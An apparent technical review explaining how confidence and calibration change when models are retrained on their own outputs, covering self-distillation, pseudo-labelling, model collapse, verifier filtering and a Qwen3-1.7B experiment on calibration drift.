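Zhang and Sabuncu measured ECE after a single generation, with the original labels mixed in. On three image datasets, self-distilled models had a lower ECE than models trained only on labels, and generally lower than models trained with label smoothing. The student's ECE was almost identical to the teacher's when both models' logits were divided by the temperature $T$ during training, but the student was usually much better calibrated when only the teacher's were.

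If a student matches its targets exactly, the effect of the temperature $T$ on its confidence depends on whose logits are divided by $T$. If both the teacher's and the student's logits are divided, the student learns the same logits as the teacher and has the same confidence at the normal temperature of 1. If only the teacher's logits are divided, the student learns logits that are $T$ times smaller, and a second round would divide them by $T$ again.

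Suppose a two-class model is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.99. If $T = 2$ and each student exactly matches its teacher's softened predictions, confidence falls to 0.91, 0.76 and 0.64 over the next three rounds. Accuracy stays at 80%, so the signed gap goes from +0.19 to +0.11, −0.04 and −0.16. Calibration is best after the second round and worsens in the third as confidence falls further below accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu saw the corresponding reversal as they raised the temperature in a single round. With a weight of 0.4 on the original labels, ECE was relatively large at temperatures above 3, probably because the teacher's predictions were too unconfident. Test accuracy was still high at a temperature of 4, so choosing the temperature by accuracy alone would have produced a badly calibrated model.

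### An experiment in which the gain reverses

*Iterative Distillation for Better Uncertainty Estimates in Multitask Emotion Recognition* (Deng, Wu and Shi, 2021) gives the values for each generation. The networks take video of faces and predict the expression, twelve facial movements, and how pleasant and intense the emotion is. In each round, the teacher is an ensemble of five networks. Their averaged predictions are the targets for five students, which form the next teacher. The table gives the average NLL of the individual networks on validation data, with two of the facial movements shown separately.

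| Round | Expression | Mean of 12 movements | Raised lip corners | Pressed lips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.052 | 0.430 | 0.380 | 0.459 |
| 1 | 0.911 | 0.387 | 0.379 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.381 | 0.383 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.381 | 0.400 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.957 | 0.381 | 0.421 | 0.271 |

Different outputs of the same network can have different best rounds. For expressions, nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and NLL began to worsen after the second. The mean over the facial movements hardly changed from round 2 onwards, although predictions of raised lip corners got steadily worse after the first round and those of pressed lips were still improving in the fourth.

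The best round differed again on other measures. The combined score for all the emotion tasks was highest in round 3, whereas the ensembles were best at recognising images without faces in round 2. Deng and colleagues attribute the later decline in the task score to too much regularisation, following Mobahi and colleagues' account of repeated fitting. Soft targets could also have made the later models underconfident, but this cannot be determined from NLL alone, because overconfidence and lost accuracy also worsen NLL.

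Temperature scaling lowered the expression NLL of the round 0 networks from 1.052 to 0.998, while one round of distillation lowered it to 0.911. Most of the first-round gain must therefore have involved more than a uniform change in confidence. Some of it probably came from the ensemble, since the average of five networks is a better teacher than any one of them, an advantage that a chain of single models would not have had.

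### Signal and noise in a linear classifier

A simple model can be used to calculate why the gains run out. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, study a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clusters of points in $N$ dimensions. It is trained on $M$ examples, some of them mislabelled. The cluster centres lie at distance 1 on either side of the origin, and the noise around each centre has variance $\Delta$ in every dimension. The analysis uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not mathematically rigorous, but its predictions agreed well with simulations.

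When the classes are equally common, two numbers determine the error on new data. The signal $m$ measures how far the classifier's score separates the cluster centres, and $\sqrt{\Delta Q}$ is the spread of the score around them, where $Q$ is the average squared weight. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the error is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\Delta Q}}\right)$$

If both numbers are 1, for instance, the error is 16%. Doubling the spread without changing the signal raises it to 31%.

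Takanami and colleagues track these numbers over the rounds for $M/N = 1$, $\Delta = 1.2$ and 30% wrong labels, with very strong regularisation in each round. The signal peaks in the first few rounds, but the spread keeps growing, so more rounds make the classifier worse. Stopping near the peak gave almost the same error as tuning the settings of all the rounds together. They call the spread predictive uncertainty and link it to Zhang and Sabuncu's findings. However, the spread differs from the entropy of a model's probabilities, and a larger spread does not mean that the classifier reports lower confidence.

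With very strong regularisation and equally common classes, they also find that endless repetition ends at random guessing whenever $M/N < \Delta^2$. The example above meets this condition, since $\Delta^2$ is 1.44. In this limit, the new weight vector is proportional to a sum over the training inputs, each multiplied by the score it received from the previous classifier:

$$w_{t+1} \propto \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} (w_t \cdot x_\mu)\,x_\mu$$

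Repeating this step turns $w$ towards the direction in which the training inputs vary most, much as repeated kernel regression favours the component with the largest eigenvalue. That direction is related to the difference between the classes when there is plenty of data and little noise, but with few examples and a lot of noise, chance variation in the inputs determines it, and $w$ loses the information from the original labels.

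With tuned regularisation, the benefit of retraining depends on how much data there is. Takanami and colleagues studied a case where 40% of the labels were wrong and $\Delta = 0.5$. With at least ten examples per dimension, three rounds brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on correct labels. With very few examples, even ten rounds helped little, because the first classifier was too poor to correct the labels. The largest gains came in between, where the first classifier was good enough to correct mistakes but still had room to improve.

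Unequal class sizes can also lead the classifier to put most inputs into one class. Regularisation shrinks the weights but not the bias, the constant term in the score, so the bias can come to dominate. Holding the bias at its round 0 value largely prevented this.

*Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) models distillation chains in which every student starts from the same configuration. In this model, the parameters describing the trade-off between reliability and safety approach a fixed point at a rate expressed as a characteristic number of generations. This result is theoretical and does not show that calibration stabilizes in a trained classifier.

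### Why soft and hard targets move confidence differently

Takanami and colleagues also compared soft and hard targets over a single round. In their model, most of the gain came from correcting wrong labels, and hard targets often did this nearly as well as soft ones. When no labels were wrong, a round of self-distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4%. They also retrained the last layer of a pretrained network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, and hard targets again brought a substantial gain. The choice of target may therefore matter little for accuracy, but it can greatly affect confidence.

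The difference comes from the training gradient. If $t_k$ is the target probability of class $k$ and $q_k$ the student's probability, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - t_k$$

If the student's probability rises above a soft target, the gradient pushes it back down. The probability can't rise above a hard target of 1, so the gradient keeps pushing it up, even if the label is wrong.

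Soft targets therefore keep a student's confidence close to its teacher's, but two effects tend to lower it. First, training may stop before the student fully matches the teacher, as in Zhang and Sabuncu's explanation. Second, a student cannot always reproduce the differences between its teacher's predictions. Suppose the teacher gives one image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, and gives a similar image 0.3 and 0.7. A student that treats the images alike does best by predicting the average, 0.6 and 0.4, for both. Its confidence is then 0.6, compared with the teacher's average of 0.8. The next student learns from these softer predictions and can lose confidence in the same way.

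Now suppose the training set contains 100 images that a model cannot tell apart, of which 60 show cats and 40 show dogs. A well-calibrated teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 for each of them. The student's best fit depends on the targets:

| Targets for the 100 images | Confidence in "cat" | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.60 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.60 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities softened with $T = 2$ | 0.55 | −0.05 |
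| Teacher's most probable class | 1.00 | +0.40 |

Accuracy is 0.60 in every row because the answer is always "cat". The original labels are also hard, but 40 of them are "dog", which keeps the student's confidence down. Choosing the most probable class changes those 40 labels to "cat", so the labels no longer show any ambiguity. In this example, later rounds do no further damage because the next teacher also answers "cat" every time.

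A better-calibrated teacher can pass on its calibration through soft targets, which don't lower confidence by a fixed amount. Two recent papers report results consistent with this, but they cover only one round and use a stronger or better-informed teacher. *GenRecal* (2025) compares two versions of a model that answers questions about images. The version distilled from a larger teacher had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, close to the teacher's 0.11, while the version with ordinary fine-tuning had 0.21. Average confidence on wrong answers was 0.58 with distillation and 0.71 without it. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) reports that video classifiers trained by ensembles that had additional types of input generally had a lower ECE than a classifier trained on the true labels. In self-distillation, the teacher is no better informed than the student, so there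 is less reason to expect the teacher's confidence to be right.

### Growing surer of mistakes

When only a few images have labels, a common method is pseudo-labelling, in which the model's predictions serve as targets for the rest. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied what happens when some of those predictions are wrong. The network can fit its own mistakes, grow more confident in them and become harder to correct, which they call confirmation bias. They updated the pseudo-labels after every pass through the data, so each pass acted as a short round of self-training that always included the labelled images.

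Hard pseudo-labels are an obvious cause of confirmation bias. Arazo and colleagues used soft ones, which they had found to work better, but also penalised the entropy of the predictions to concentrate each one on a single class. This penalty can raise confidence even when the targets are soft. At the start of a round, the targets are the model's own predictions, so the cross-entropy gradient on an unlabelled image is zero. Only the penalty changes the confidence at that point, and it always raises it. The more confident predictions then become the next targets.

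The effect can build up quickly. For a single two-class image, minimising the cross-entropy plus 0.4 times the entropy, the weight Arazo and colleagues used, raises a confidence of 0.60 to 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.96 over five rounds. This calculation ignores other images, which can counteract the rise in a real network. The calculated rise is the same for right and wrong predictions because it doesn't depend on the true class.

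To track the bias, Arazo and colleagues averaged the following quantity over all the images that the network got wrong, where $q_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $C$ the number of classes:

$$r = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ln q_c$$

With ten classes, Arazo and colleagues' measure of confidence in wrong answers is 2.30 when all classes are equally probable and about 6.1 when a wrong class has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest. It rose sharply during training with plain pseudo-labelling. The measure excludes correct answers, which also affect overall calibration, and the researchers did not report ECE.

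They tested two remedies. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and blends their targets to match, which discourages extreme probabilities. The other remedy guarantees at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. The table gives validation errors on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
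| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

Confirmation bias did far more damage when labels were scarce. With 500 labels, an ordinary batch of 100 contained only about one labelled image, which left little to correct the network's early mistakes. Both remedies also lowered $r$, which supports the view that growing confidence in wrong answers was part of the problem.

Some pressure towards certainty helped the network learn from unlabelled images, provided that enough correct labels kept its mistakes in check. With both remedies in place and 500 labels, the error was 13.68% at the usual entropy weight of 0.4, but it rose to 25.92% at a weight of 2 and to 23.50% at 0.1.

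## Distributions re-estimated from their own samples

Training only on the model's most probable answer removes the ambiguity from the training targets. If answers are instead drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, the model still becomes more certain over the rounds. Each answer appears, on average, in proportion to its probability, but each round draws a limited number of answers, and chance variation among them is enough to increase the model's certainty.

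### Why resampling reduces diversity

The simplest such model is a list of probabilities $p_k$, one for each option. In each round it produces $N$ independent samples, and the next model sets each option's probability to its share of the samples. If eight of ten samples show an option that had probability 0.7, its new probability is 0.8.

These estimates are unbiased, since the expected new probability of each option equals the old one. Sumit and colleagues express the same fact for language models as a zero expected gradient. Expected entropy still falls because entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average of several distributions is at least as high as the average of their entropies. The possible next distributions average out to the current one, so their average entropy must be lower than the current entropy. With options at 0.7 and 0.3 and $N = 10$, entropy starts at 0.61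 nats and averages 0.56 after one round. It rises in about a third of runs, for example when the samples split six to four, but the falls tend to be larger than the rises.

An exact rule exists for another measure of diversity, the chance that two independent draws differ:

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Drawing twice from the new distribution amounts to picking twice, with replacement, from the $N$ samples. With probability $1/N$ both picks land on the same sample and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the old distribution, which differ with probability $D_t$. Therefore

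$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) D_t$$

The same rule describes genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. For two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, $D$ starts at 0.42 and falls to about 0.25 in five rounds when $N = 10$. It halves roughly every 7 rounds when $N$ is 10 and every 693 rounds when $N$ is 1,000.

A larger fixed sample only delays the loss of diversity, but a sample that grows fast enough can keep the loss from becoming total. If $N$ starts at 10 and doubles every round, 81% of the original diversity is never lost, whereas if $N$ grows linearly, all of it eventually is. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives a threshold on the synthetic sample size for a broader class of estimation problems, and shows that a large bias in the estimator can cause collapse much sooner.

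Rare options tend to disappear first. An option with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and once its estimated probability is zero it can never return. Eventually only one option remains. Each option's estimated probability therefore ends at either 0 or 1, and because its expected value never changes, the chance that an option is the one that remains equals its original probability.

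### From a calibrated start to certainty

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 on a large group of similar questions, and the first answer is right on 70% of them and the second on the rest. The model is calibrated. If it re-estimates these probabilities from its own samples, it finally settles on the first answer in 70% of runs and on the second in 30%. Its expected accuracy is then

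$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

and its confidence is 1. The signed gap of +0.42 equals the original value of $D$. This holds for any number of options if each is right as often as its starting probability implies, so a calibrated model that was more uncertain ends up more overconfident.

The path to this point is easiest to follow if the model also answers test questions by sampling. Its expected accuracy then stays at 0.58 in every round because the expected probabilities do not change. The mean confidence in the sampled answer is $1 - D_t$, so the expected signed gap is $D_0 - D_t$. The table uses $N = 10$.

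| Round | $D$ | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.17 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.58 | +0.27 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.58 | +0.37 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | +0.42 |

If the model gives its most probable answer instead, accuracy starts at 0.70 and falls to the same 0.58. After one round, mean confidence is 0.71 and accuracy is 0.66. Most of this gap comes from lost accuracy, because the worse answer sometimes appears more often than the better one in the ten samples.

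An underconfident model would become better calibrated for a while. If the first answer were right on 90% of the questions, sampled answers would have an accuracy of 0.66 and a signed gap of −0.08 at round 0. The gap would reach almost exactly zero at round 2, then grow to +0.09 by round 5 and eventually to +0.34. The loop provides no signal to stop at round 2.

### Collapse in Gaussians and in text

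Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the discrete process ends on a single option. They also prove that the variance of a Gaussian tends to zero with probability 1 when each round draws a fixed number of samples, makes unbiased estimates of the mean and variance, and passes the fitted distribution to the next round for sampling.

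The variance usually shrinks over many rounds even though each estimate of it is unbiased. Every round multiplies the variance by a random factor with an average of 1, but the product of many such factors is usually tiny and very occasionally enormous. With ten samples per round, the geometric mean of the variance shrinks by about 11% a round, falling to 32% of its original value after ten rounds. At that variance, an interval that should contain 95% of the real data contains only about 73%, even if the mean has not moved.

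Shumailov and colleagues treat finite sampling as the primary cause of model collapse. Further errors arise when the model cannot represent the true distribution or training does not find the best fit. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, and these continuations formed a dataset of the original size for the next round.

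Perplexity on real text is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, and lower is better. Fine-tuning on the original data reduced it from 115 to 34. Over the following nine rounds, training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points. In a second set-up, where each round's data included a random 10% of the original text and the models trained for ten passes instead of five, perplexity rose only slightly.

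Later models wrote more passages to which the round 0 model assigned high probability, but also more that it would almost never have written. By round 9, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Discouraging repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The models in this experiment generated text by beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations instead of sampling them. This favours likely text even without chance variation, so the experiment does not isolate the drift in the two-option example. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.3, a probability of 0.7 in a choice between two options becomes 0.94 after one round and more than 0.999 after two, however many samples the loop draws. The experiment also relies on perplexity, which, like NLL, cannot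 separate overconfidence from lost accuracy.

### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most collapse experiments discard the old data in every round, whereas on the web, generated text is added to existing human text. They therefore compared replacing the data with accumulating it, which means training each new model on the original data and everything generated since.

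The experiments used language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset as large as the original, and a newly initialised model was trained. When the generated data replaced the earlier data, test cross-entropy rose for every model size, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When the generated data was added to the earlier data, test cross-entropy stayed level or fell.

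In a control experiment, the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so more training data alone did not explain the difference.

A regression model shows why the original data matter. Each round fits a linear model without a penalty and adds fresh noise to its predictions to make the next labels. Errors therefore build up, unlike in the penalised, noise-free refits of Mobahi and colleagues, where predictions shrink to zero. With $d$ input variables, $T$ examples per round and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected test error after $n$ fits is

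$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times
\begin{cases}
n & \text{if new data replace the old}\\[2pt]
\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i^2 & \text{if data accumulate}
\end{cases}$$

At the $i$-th fit, the newest batch makes up $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these contributions never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. If the dataset grows but all of it comes from the latest model, the contributions are $1/i$, and their sum grows without bound. The table gives the error relative to the first fit.

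| Number of fits | Replaced | Growing, all generated by the latest model | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

Accumulation also protects calibration in the two-option example. Suppose the initial probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 came from ten real observations, which stay in the data while each round adds ten samples. The round that brings the data to $i$ batches multiplies the expected diversity by $1 - 1/(10\,i^2)$. Expected diversity converges to 0.39 instead of zero, and the signed gap for sampled answers never exceeds +0.03, compared with +0.42 under replacement. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a similar result for Gaussians. With $n$ samples per round, the expected variance converges to a fraction $\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})/(\pi/\sqrt{n})$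 of its initial value, which is 98% for $n = 100$.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, even if it gets somewhat worse. They trained image generators on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces. When each round's samples replaced the earlier data, the generators eventually produced only one kind of face. Adding the samples to the earlier data slowed the decline considerably, but the error kept rising and details such as glasses disappeared. They mention a study in which another architecture, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even when data accumulated. For a model that generates the shapes of molecules, most of the deterioration under replacement came in the first round, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds.

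In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that a constant proportion of real data ensures convergence in their analysis of transformers. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes stability to the quality of the initial fit, the growth of the training set and the share of real data. Stability does not guarantee calibration, however. Mixing reference answers into Sumit and colleagues' loop left the model underconfident.

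### Verifiers that bring in outside information

When little real data is available, a verifier can reject poor samples before training. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that even imperfect verifiers prevented collapse in models that calculated matrix eigenvalues or summarised news. But a verifier that helps in one round may not keep helping in later rounds.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this in linear regression. The true coefficients are $\theta^*$, and the verifier has its own approximate idea of them, centred on $\theta_c$. It accepts an example with input $x$ and generated label $y$ if

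$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where $r$ controls how strict the verifier is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier reveals only whether it accepts each example, but its choices still pull the next estimate towards $\theta_c$. This reduces the chance error that came from the limited real data, at the cost of introducing the verifier's own bias. One round improves the model if there are enough verified samples and the reduction in variance outweighs the bias.

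Over many rounds, the estimate converges to $\theta_c$ if the number of verified samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. In a simplified case with one coefficient and unlimited samples, each round might shrink the distance to $\theta_c$ to 70% of its previous value. If the initial estimate is unbiased with variance 1, and the verifier's bias is $b$, the expected squared error after $k$ rounds is $0.7^{2k} + (1 - 0.7^k)^2 b^2$.

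| Round | $b = 0$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 2.13 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

With an unbiased verifier, the model approaches the truth. With a bias of 0.5, the error is lowest around round 5 and then rises slightly, but stays much lower than at the start. With a bias of 1.5, the first round reduces the error, but by round 3 it is higher than at round 0. A successful first round is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good enough for many rounds.

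Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator that started with only 500 handwritten digits. A second network scored how realistic each image looked, and the loop kept the best 10% for each digit. They measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. After 40 rounds, the best model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without this verification, the images degraded severely.

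The strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images, so it passed on information that the generator had not received directly. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an early plateau or even a decline. Even the strongest verifier rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate.

They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, keeping only the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering they fluctuated around the starting value. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that performance on mathematical reasoning first improved and then declined when each round used the same amount of filtered data. Increasing the amount each round generally gave a smoother improvement.

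### When the filter narrows the data

Selection can undo the protection that comes from accumulating data. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital or bank that checks generated data against its own records, which represent only part of the population. Its filter keeps samples near a local target and rejects valid but unfamiliar ones. For Gaussians, they prove that if the loop starts close enough to the target, the variance tends to zero even though the original data remain in the pool.

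If each round generates a large batch and keeps the half closest to the mean, the selected samples have 14% of the variance of the distribution they came from. As these samples accumulate, the original observations make up a shrinking share of the data, and the pooled variance falls to about 15% of its initial value after nine rounds and to 2% after 99. The decline follows a power law, so it is fast at first and slow later, as in the theorem. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity by combining reference information from several institutions without sharing the institutions' raw data.

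A filter can also use the model's own confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, show that without enough real data, errors grow exponentially during recursive training, but that filtering outputs by internal confidence scores can prevent collapse even if all the training data are synthetic. According to Sumit and colleagues, this method generates several candidate answers per prompt and scores them with the fixed base model, so the selection standard stays the same from round to round.

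Preventing collapse in this sense does not necessarily preserve calibration. In the two-option example, ten samples might contain seven of the first answer and three of the second. Keeping the five with the highest confidence leaves only the first answer. With this filter, accuracy stays at 0.70 instead of falling to 0.58, but confidence rises to 1 in a single round and the signed gap rises to +0.30.

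Studies of model collapse mostly measure quality and diversity, using metrics such as perplexity, FID and variance, so they would not detect this kind of harm. Sumit and colleagues measured it in a small test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, and compared it with a model trained on a random half. Calibration drift was +0.046 for the confident half and −0.003 for the random half. The test used one random seed and a simpler filter than the one Fu and colleagues analyse, so it does not contradict their proof.

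## Qwen3-1.7B retrained five times on its own unfiltered answers

Sumit and colleagues ran 19 versions of the same loop, including the one with a confidence filter. They used three random seeds for eight of the versions and one seed for the others. In the standard version, nothing checks or filters the answers, so changes in confidence come from how the model samples its own text and trains on it. They altered one part of the loop at a time and traced most of the sharpening to two ordinary design choices.

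### The loop and the test

The 3,000 trivia questions come from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B samples one answer of at most 32 tokens to each question. The sampling temperature is 1, and top-p sampling restricts each step to the most probable tokens that together have at least 95% of the probability. Sumit and colleagues then train the model on these answers for two full passes through the data. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and merge these weights into the model before the next round.

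The test has 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions that does not overlap with the training questions. Confidence is the probability of the model's top-ranked option letter. Language models tend to favour certain letters regardless of the question, so Sumit and colleagues subtract each letter's average log-probability over the whole test, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

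The experiment therefore trains the model on short written answers but measures its confidence in option letters. This makes it a good test of side effects, but it doesn't show how the model's confidence in its trivia answers changes or how many of those answers are correct.

### Why they calibrate the model first

At round 0, the model answers 57.3% of the test questions correctly with a mean confidence of 0.963. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.391, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Almost anything that lowers its confidence will therefore lower its ECE, even if the confidence becomes no more trustworthy.

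A rise in confidence, however, would barely show, because the model already gives its answer a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. Sumit and colleagues therefore report calibration drift, which starts from a calibrated round 0 model. They fit the temperature on a random half of the test questions, measure the drift at round 5 on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

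The fitted temperature averages 10.5, which is very high. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.999999 and divides the rest equally among three other options, the logit of its answer is 14.9 higher than each of the others. Dividing by 10.5 reduces this gap to 1.42 and the confidence to 0.58, close to the model's accuracy. If training made the original gap 20% larger, the raw confidence would rise by less than one part in a million, but the calibrated confidence would rise from 0.58 to 0.65.

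### What changed in five rounds

The table compares the starting model with the average over the three seeds at round 5.

| Measure | Round 0 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Raw ECE | 0.391 | 0.406 |
| Calibration drift | 0 | +0.049 |

Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but calibrated confidence rose from roughly 0.57 to 0.62. The model became more confident without becoming more accurate.

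The model's ranking of its answers by confidence also got worse at the top. Average precision is calculated by taking, at each correct answer, the share of correct answers among it and all those ranked above it, then averaging these shares. It depends most on the answers near the top of the ranking. It fell by between 0.029 and 0.050 in all three seeds, and each seed's 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Of the 120 answers in the most confident fifth, about 104 were correct at round 0 and 96 at round 5. Someone who accepted only the model's most confident answers would therefore see more mistakes, even though overall accuracy had barely changed. No temperature can reliably fix this, because wrong answers have moved up the ranking.

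The drift was small and had little effect on ECE. With the original temperature, ECE at round 5 was 0.090, and refitting the temperature on labels lowered it only to 0.089. The test is also too small for ECE to detect such a change well. If 300 questions fall equally into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. The signed gap is more sensitive to a general rise in confidence because it averages over all the questions.

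### Whether calibration fails before accuracy

Sumit and colleagues set out to test whether calibration worsens in an earlier round than accuracy. They wrote the test into their analysis code before the main runs, including a minimum effect of 0.02. One of the three seeds supported the hypothesis. The other two were inconclusive because the change in raw calibration was below the minimum, which is unsurprising because the model's confidence had so little room to rise. Accuracy never worsened in any run, so the experiment couldn't show how far in advance worsening calibration might warn of a fall in accuracy.

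*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) claims to have found an early warning of falling accuracy. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on school mathematics problems, with unfiltered model-generated examples making up 30% of the data. Over three rounds, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.08 to 0.14, 0.21 and 0.28, while accuracy fell from 24.1% to 23.8%, 21.3% and 18.9%. Calibration appears to worsen one round before accuracy. But another table in the paper gives an accuracy of 19.3% for what seems to be the same first round. If that figure is right, accuracy fell sharply in the same round that calibration worsened, so there was no early warning. I would not rely on this result unless someone resolves the discrepancy.

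Better evidence comes from *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), which used a different kind of repeated training. It fine-tuned language models on a sequence of tasks with human-provided labels. The models give a set of options rather than a single answer, and the set should contain the correct option 90% of the time. Each set includes every option whose probability reaches a threshold, chosen so that the correct option reaches it in about 90% of held-out examples. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct option.

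Coverage can fall even when the model's first choice stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the correct option ranks second with a probability of 0.08. If training lowers this probability to 0.02, the option drops out of the set, but accuracy doesn't change because the model's first choice was already wrong.

Across three model families and seven sequences of classification tasks, coverage fell on average about 3.4 times as much as accuracy. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage dropped from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the starting value. Methods that preserved accuracy on old tasks did little to preserve coverage. With the best of them, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points over the hardest sequence, but coverage fell by 22.8.

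Part of the contrast arises because some models had little accuracy to lose. In the detailed example for Pythia-1.4B, training on one task cut coverage on a second, unrelated task from 0.87 to 0.34 and changed accuracy on that second task by two points. Its accuracy there started at only 0.30, and the task has three possible answers, so the model was already guessing.

Shihab and colleagues also report that changes in the distribution of the model's scores explain 89% of the variation in coverage loss, compared with 18% for changes in accuracy. The 89% figure is high partly because both quantities compare the same two cumulative distributions. The change in scores is measured as the largest difference between the old and new distributions, and the change in coverage is their difference at the threshold.

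Most of the lost coverage came from keeping old thresholds after the model had changed. On the hardest sequence, Llama-3 8B lost 33.1 points of coverage with the old thresholds. Fitting a new temperature for each task reduced the loss to 11.4 points, and refitting each task's threshold on 200 held-out examples reduced it to 1.8. The original temperature in Sumit and colleagues' loop can become outdated in the same way. However, training on labelled tasks had a much larger effect than training on the model's own answers.

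### Why exact samples give no push on average

A model that learns from its own answers might seem bound to become more confident in them. Sumit and colleagues show that this isn't so when the answers are exact samples from the model's distribution and the loss is cross-entropy. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

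The probabilities in the numerator and denominator cancel, and what remains is the gradient of their sum, which is always 1.

If a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3, training on a sampled A raises A's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training on a sampled B lowers it in proportion to 0.7. The model samples A 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average change is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$. A confident model usually samples its most likely answer, but each of those samples changes the logits much less than a sample of a rare alternative does.

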